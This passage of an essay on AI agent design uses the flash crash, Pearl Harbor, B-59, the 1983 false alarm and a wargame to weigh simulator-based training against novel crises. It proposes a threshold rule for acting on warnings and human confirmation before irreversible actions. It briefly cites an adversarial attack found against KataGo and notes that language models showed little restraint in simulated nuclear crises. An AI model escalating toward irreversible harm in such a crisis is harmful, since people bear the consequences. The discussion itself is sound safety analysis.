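Investors were already nervous when an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. A program sold them at a target rate of 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then resold many of them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

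The selling program treated high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. For example, if traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If they doubled the volume by passing the same contracts around, it would try to sell 18,000, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

High-frequency traders, who were the most active, did not behave unusually during the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed every trade in these contracts that day and on the three days before, and found that the link between these traders' purchases and price changes stayed the same. Short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts at a time, less than a tenth of what the company wanted to sell.

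A designer could have tested a selling program like this the day before the crash by running it alongside simulated copies of other trading programs. Replaying recorded prices would not have revealed the problem, because they do not react to new sales. The crash was unplanned and arose from familiar strategies in an unfamiliar combination.

| Event | What was unfamiliar | What a designer could have added |
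|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | Torpedoes that worked in 45 feet of water | A wider range for the minimum depth |
| B-59 | An undelivered message and a hidden nuclear weapon | Lost messages and submarines with unknown weapons |
| 1983 alarm | A clear warning of an attack that wasn't happening | Convincing false alarms at a realistic rate |
| Millennium Challenge | A first strike from several directions at once | A Red side free to attack first |
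| Flash crash | Programs that amplified each other's trades | Many trading programs in one market |

### The argument against coverage

These cases can help to test a general argument against relying on varied training:

1. Designers can vary only what they can describe.
2. Adversaries look for what an agent has not prepared for.
3. Therefore, some crises will fall outside the agent's training.

The best-known support for the claim about designers is Schelling's remark that a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". The Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, traces the remark to an essay on wargames that he published in 1987. Although it fits his foreword to Wohlstetter's book well, the foreword addresses a different problem, which is that planners dismiss some possibilities. The 75-foot assumption was written in a letter, so anyone who read it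 could have questioned it.

Designers only have to list a simulator's features, because random draws can combine them. Twenty features that can each be on or off give more than a million possible settings. All five events mostly combined things that somebody already knew about, such as torpedoes and shallow harbours, or lost messages and nuclear weapons. Random draws could have produced some of these combinations, although one that came up rarely might have had little effect on what the agent learned.

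Automated search can also find things that designers did not foresee. Wang and colleagues' attacker discovered the cyclic attack on KataGo by playing. Schelling made a similar argument about people, that games can produce insights that analysis alone can't because the other players may think of things that would never occur to the analyst. In the wargame, Van Riper thought of things that had not occurred to Blue. Schelling's remark therefore supports adding independent opponents more than it supports giving up on training.

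Search can still find only moves that the simulator allows. Van Riper's side offered several times to negotiate, and Blue refused each time. He acknowledges that the organizers could not have let negotiations succeed, because the exercise needed a war, so the two sides could not have reached a settlement however well they played. A search program in a similar simulator would find better ways to fight but no settlement, and developers might wrongly conclude that no peaceful option existed.

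The claim that adversaries look for gaps fits only two of the cases. Japan adapted its torpedoes to a harbour that the defenders thought was safe, and Van Riper built his plan around Blue's habits. In the other three cases, nobody was looking for a gap. The United States had even tried to explain its explosive signals to the Soviet Union.

Like KataGo's attackers, Van Riper had plenty to study, in his case more than a decade of American operations. Many governments would know much less about a rival's AI agent.

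The conclusion still seems right, because no simulator will include every hidden weapon or change of government. But varied training would be useless in the crises it leaves out only if agents behaved badly whenever they met something they had not practised with. People don't always behave badly in such cases, since Petrov did not need to know about the sunlit clouds to avoid a disaster in 1983.

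### When to wait and when to act

An agent that does not understand a situation can often delay, check the evidence or choose a reversible action. In both Orlov's and Ketov's accounts of B-59, a short delay and a second opinion helped prevent a launch. In the flash crash, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no orders could be carried out. Prices stabilized when trading resumed.

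Doubting a surprising warning is not always cautious. At Pearl Harbor, a radar set detected the approaching aircraft in time to give warning, but the defenders mistook the report for an error, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *US Marines at Pearl Harbor*. Petrov reacted in much the same way 42 years later, when the warning was in fact false.

The difference is easier to see with a simple calculation. Let q be the probability that a warning is real, B the harm that acting would prevent if it is real, and C the harm that acting would cause if it is false. Acting has a better expected result than waiting if

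q · B > (1 − q) · C, or equivalently q > C / (B + C).

Sending crews to their guns at Pearl Harbor would have taken little effort and could have prevented a lot of harm. If C is 1 and B is 100, crews should go once the warning has about a 1% chance of being real. For a nuclear launch in response to the 1983 alarm, the values are closer to the reverse, because a launch could start a war and would not stop missiles already on their way. If C is 100 and B is 1, launching makes sense only if the alarm has more than about a 99% chance of being real. A warning with a 27% chance of being real would therefore justify alerting the defences but not launching.

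Delay is dangerous when the chance to act is about to disappear, as it was when the radar detected the aircraft. Delay can also make a decision harder. In Orlov's account, the air inside B-59 got worse every hour it stayed underwater, and the captain was exhausted by the time he called for the torpedo.

Waiting in the wrong place can invite an attack. Schelling observed that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target", and thought Japan would have called off its attack if the US fleet had not been at Pearl Harbor. Similarly, keeping Blue's ships in the Gulf preserved the option of a quick invasion but also gave Van Riper a reason to strike first.

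Caution can fail if everyone adopts it at once. During the flash crash, some trading systems shut down automatically. Their operators told regulators they feared a "cataclysmic event" that their strategies were not designed to handle, and many stopped trading or offered much worse prices. Each decision was sensible for the firm that made it, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers or sellers. A few trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The regulators concluded that one firm can withdraw without much effect, but that a crisis can develop if many withdraw at once. A developer who tests a cautious agent alone would miss this problem.

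An agent must also recognize when it should slow down. Experiments on detecting novelty show that some agents can do this, but KataGo kept predicting an almost certain win until just before it lost. One alternative is to require independent confirmation before certain actions, such as any attack, even if the agent detects nothing unusual. Designers can probably list irreversible actions more completely than they can list the events that might lead an agent to take them.

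This approach still depends on recognizing which actions are dangerous. A rule that required confirmation before an attack would not have covered the signals dropped near B-59, because the US Navy considered them harmless. Captain John Peterson, who took part in the hunt for the submarine, later acknowledged that the signals might have sounded very different to the sailors below.

### How much five cases can establish

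Five cases are too few to show how often a designer could have anticipated what happened. Even if the five had been a random sample, and a good simulator could clearly have included them all, there could still be as many as 45% of crises that it could not have included, at the 95% confidence level. One of the five was a wargame, in which nobody faced the consequences of a real defeat.

In 1941, torpedo depth was one of a great many assumptions a simulator's designer could have varied, including those about fuel, weather, radar and Japanese intentions. Its importance is obvious now, which makes the designer's job look much easier than it was. Peng and colleagues varied 95 properties just to train a robot arm to push a puck. A designer who widened every range for a whole fleet might have produced an agent that prepared a little for everything and still didn't install torpedo nets in the harbour.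 Judging this kind of training by what a simulator could have included is therefore more generous than judging it by what the designer would have included.

The cases are also famous, so they may not be typical. Historians have little to write about when officers handle an unfamiliar event well on an ordinary day, and the submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years. Neither nuclear case led to a war, but chance may have helped on B-59, where Savitsky might have reached the torpedo officer if the stairway had been clear. Historians have only been able to study nuclear near misses that ended without a war, so the two cases may make human judgment look more reliable than it is.

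Most of the people in these cases also had advantages that an agent might lack. Petrov and Arkhipov knew much about the world outside their instruments and had strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war. An agent trained only in a simulator would have learned only what the simulator included. A language model would have learned far more, but the behaviour of such models in simulated nuclear crises gives little reason to expect the same restraint.

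The flash crash is the only one of the five crises in which automated systems made many of the important decisions. When some of those systems shut down, their operators tried to trade by hand but could keep up with only a few securities at a time.
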